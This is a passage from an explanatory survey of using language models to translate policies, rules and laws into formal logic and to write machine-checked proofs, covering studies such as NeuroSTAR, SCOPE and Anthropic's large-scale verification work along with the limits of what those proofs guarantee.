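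Another approach accepts that a translation may be inexact but controls the direction of the error. *Safe Autoformalization* (2026) distinguishes sufficient translations from necessary ones. A sufficient formula is at least as strict as the sentence, so anything that satisfies the formula also satisfies the sentence. An airline that wanted to avoid false promises could use a sufficient formula that grants refunds only after six hours. It would reject some valid refund requests but never approve an invalid one. A person or a system must still read the sentence to decide whether a formula is sufficient. In a small test with 20 cases, the system's own judge accepted 30 claims that a translation was sufficient or necessary. Of those the researchers could settle formally, 96% were correct.

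A system can also limit its guarantee to the parts of an argument it can prove. *Prove What You Can* (2026) has a theorem prover check each step of a language model's reasoning separately. Steps the system cannot translate or prove don't count against the answer, but the result shows whether the prover confirmed all, some or none of the reasoning.

### Language models as authors of constraints

Translated rules can also go into the constraint layers and training losses of neural networks. In October 2026, Bortolotti and colleagues tested this on 18 tasks, including Sudoku, Warcraft paths and the ROAD-R driving rules. They gave language models an English description of the rules and a list of the variables with their meanings, which removed one common source of error.

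They measured a formula's quality by counting the assignments that both it and the expert's formula allow, and those that only one of the two allows. A formula that is too permissive allows some violations, while one that is too strict forbids some correct answers, which a network with a constraint layer can then never produce.

The best model, gpt-oss-120b, averaged 0.786 across several prompts and output formats, where 1 is a perfect match. The weakest scored 0.040, and more than half of its formulas contained syntax errors. Detailed descriptions of the rules raised the average score across models from 0.330 to 0.455. Writing the rules as Python code usually worked better than writing the logic directly. All the models were open-weight, so the strongest current systems may do better.

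With the best prompt and format, three of the models produced these results on the 18 tasks:

| Model | Usable formulas | Exactly right | Too permissive | Too strict | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 18 | 16 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| olmo3-32b-think | 12 | 11 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| qwen3-8b | 11 | 10 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Nearly all the usable formulas were exactly right, which is strong evidence that language models can translate clearly described rules. Most of the smaller models' failures were also easy to notice, because the models produced no formula, a contradictory formula, or a formula that crashed the software.

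The few remaining errors are harder to find. For the Warcraft maps, gpt-oss-120b wrote rules that allow 1.75 times as many outputs as the correct rules do. A constraint layer built from them guarantees only that outputs satisfy these looser rules. Accuracy fell by only three percentage points, and Bortolotti and colleagues suggest that the network learned from its training data to avoid the extra outputs. If so, it may still produce them on unfamiliar maps.

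Accuracy is a poor test of whether a rule was translated correctly. On a task with small photographs, the network's score fell by seven points with a formula that was logically identical to the expert's, so the difference must have come from training or from how the software processed the formula. On a task with shapes, a formula from qwen3-8b allowed only 2% of the correct outputs but lowered the score by just 11 points.

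### Ambiguous sentences and traffic law

Measurements of translation quality also depend on the reference answers. In *NEUROSTAR*, Saha, Woodlief and colleagues (2026) checked four widely used collections of sentences paired with formulas in temporal logic, a language for rules about what happens always, eventually, or until something else happens. They removed 18 pairs whose formulas were wrong, were trivially true or false, or changed meaning in the version of the logic they used. In one collection, 76 of the 100 test pairs also appeared in the training data.

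Ambiguity was a bigger problem. One instruction for a robot is to go first to one place, then to a second and stay there. "First" may mean that the robot must not enter the second place before reaching the first, but the reference formula allows this. The researchers removed 60 pairs, or 31%, from the two collections with such ambiguities because the strict and loose readings lead to different formulas.

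In NeuroSTAR, four generators propose formulas, and the system computes sequences of events that one formula allows and another forbids. Language models judge each sequence against the original sentence, and the generators revise their formulas. Removing the ambiguous pairs raised NeuroSTAR's accuracy from 87.8% to 96.4% on one collection and from 75.8% to 100% on another. Many of its apparent mistakes were reasonable readings that differed from the reference.

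Real laws are much harder to translate. The sentences in one of these collections average nine words, while 108 sections of Virginia's driving code average 273. The four generators' first formulas were all equivalent 87% of the time on the short sentences, but only 25% of the time on the driving code.

The driving code had no reference formulas, so people checked the results. For each of 106 sections, they looked at one sequence of events that the final formula forbids and decided whether the law forbids it too. They confirmed 89 of the sequences, or about 84%. Saha and colleagues call the test a necessary condition for correctness. A formula can be right about one violation and wrong about others, so the test supports at most 89 formulas as correct. Some of the other 17 may also be correct, because the raters accepted a violation only when they were sure.

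Some policies may not suit a solver. In *SCOPE*, Mazza and Levi (2026) argue that the usual logical formats cannot easily express rules that require counting events in a long conversation or asking a question only after a certain earlier answer. They turn a policy into ordinary Python code that puts narrow questions to a small language model and combines the answers. A reviewer can still trace each decision to the answers behind it, but the method lacks formal guarantees because a language model, rather than a sound solver, judges whether the program matches the policy.

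### Proofs with a strong checker

In machine-checked proofs of mathematics and software, the proof is the difficult part. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes how the company's agents wrote a proof of the theorem and Lean checked every step. The agents could still have proved a slightly different theorem, so a separate program confirmed that their statement matched the one already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. The theorem is short, and many people can read it and agree on what it means.

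Software takes more effort to describe. *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* describes how Succinct, a cryptography company, used Claude to verify a protocol. People spent most of their effort on the statements and definitions, which needed dozens of rounds of review. For a full protocol, a person may have to read a thousand lines of Lean, but the company found this much easier than checking every argument in the original paper.

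The largest project so far avoided much of this work by proving a simple property. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) presented proofs that Claude had written, in a collaboration with the company Theorem, about the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The proofs run to about 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026). According to *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), on the Russian technology site OpenNET, the project's software automatically converted existing tests into formal statements, and the work uncovered hundreds of bugs that years of testing had missed.

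The original tests feed random data into a library and watch for crashes. The proofs cover every input below a size limit instead of a random sample, which is a far stronger result. Their scope is still specific, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains:

- They cover 239 entry points, not every way of using the libraries.
- They apply to inputs under 64 MB.
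- They assume a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor and of the Linux environment. Most laptops and servers use other processors, for which the compiled code is different.
- They show that the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check.

Proving that a program never crashes doesn't prove that its output is right. A decompression program that always returned an empty file would never crash. Ruling that out requires a formal description of what decompression should do. OpenNET reports that the project also proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression library, follows its published standard. That result is more informative, but it depends on someone having translated the standard into logic correctly.

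A proof also assumes that the software beneath the program works. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) reports that testing a verified version of zlib with random data revealed a memory error in the Lean runtime, which the proof did not cover. The runtime is the supporting code that every compiled Lean program uses.

Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a verification company, argue in *The proof is in the spec* (2026) that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, the main difficulty moves to choosing the right specification and assumptions. In policy checks, this was already the main difficulty. A solver can usually prove quickly that a passenger is owed a refund, but the statement to be proved changes with every question. Experts can review an airline's rules once, but they cannot review a new translation of every customer's question. An airline could avoid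 translating the questions by having customers fill in a form with the length of their delay and whether they travelled. The solver would receive these facts directly, and only the policy would need translating.
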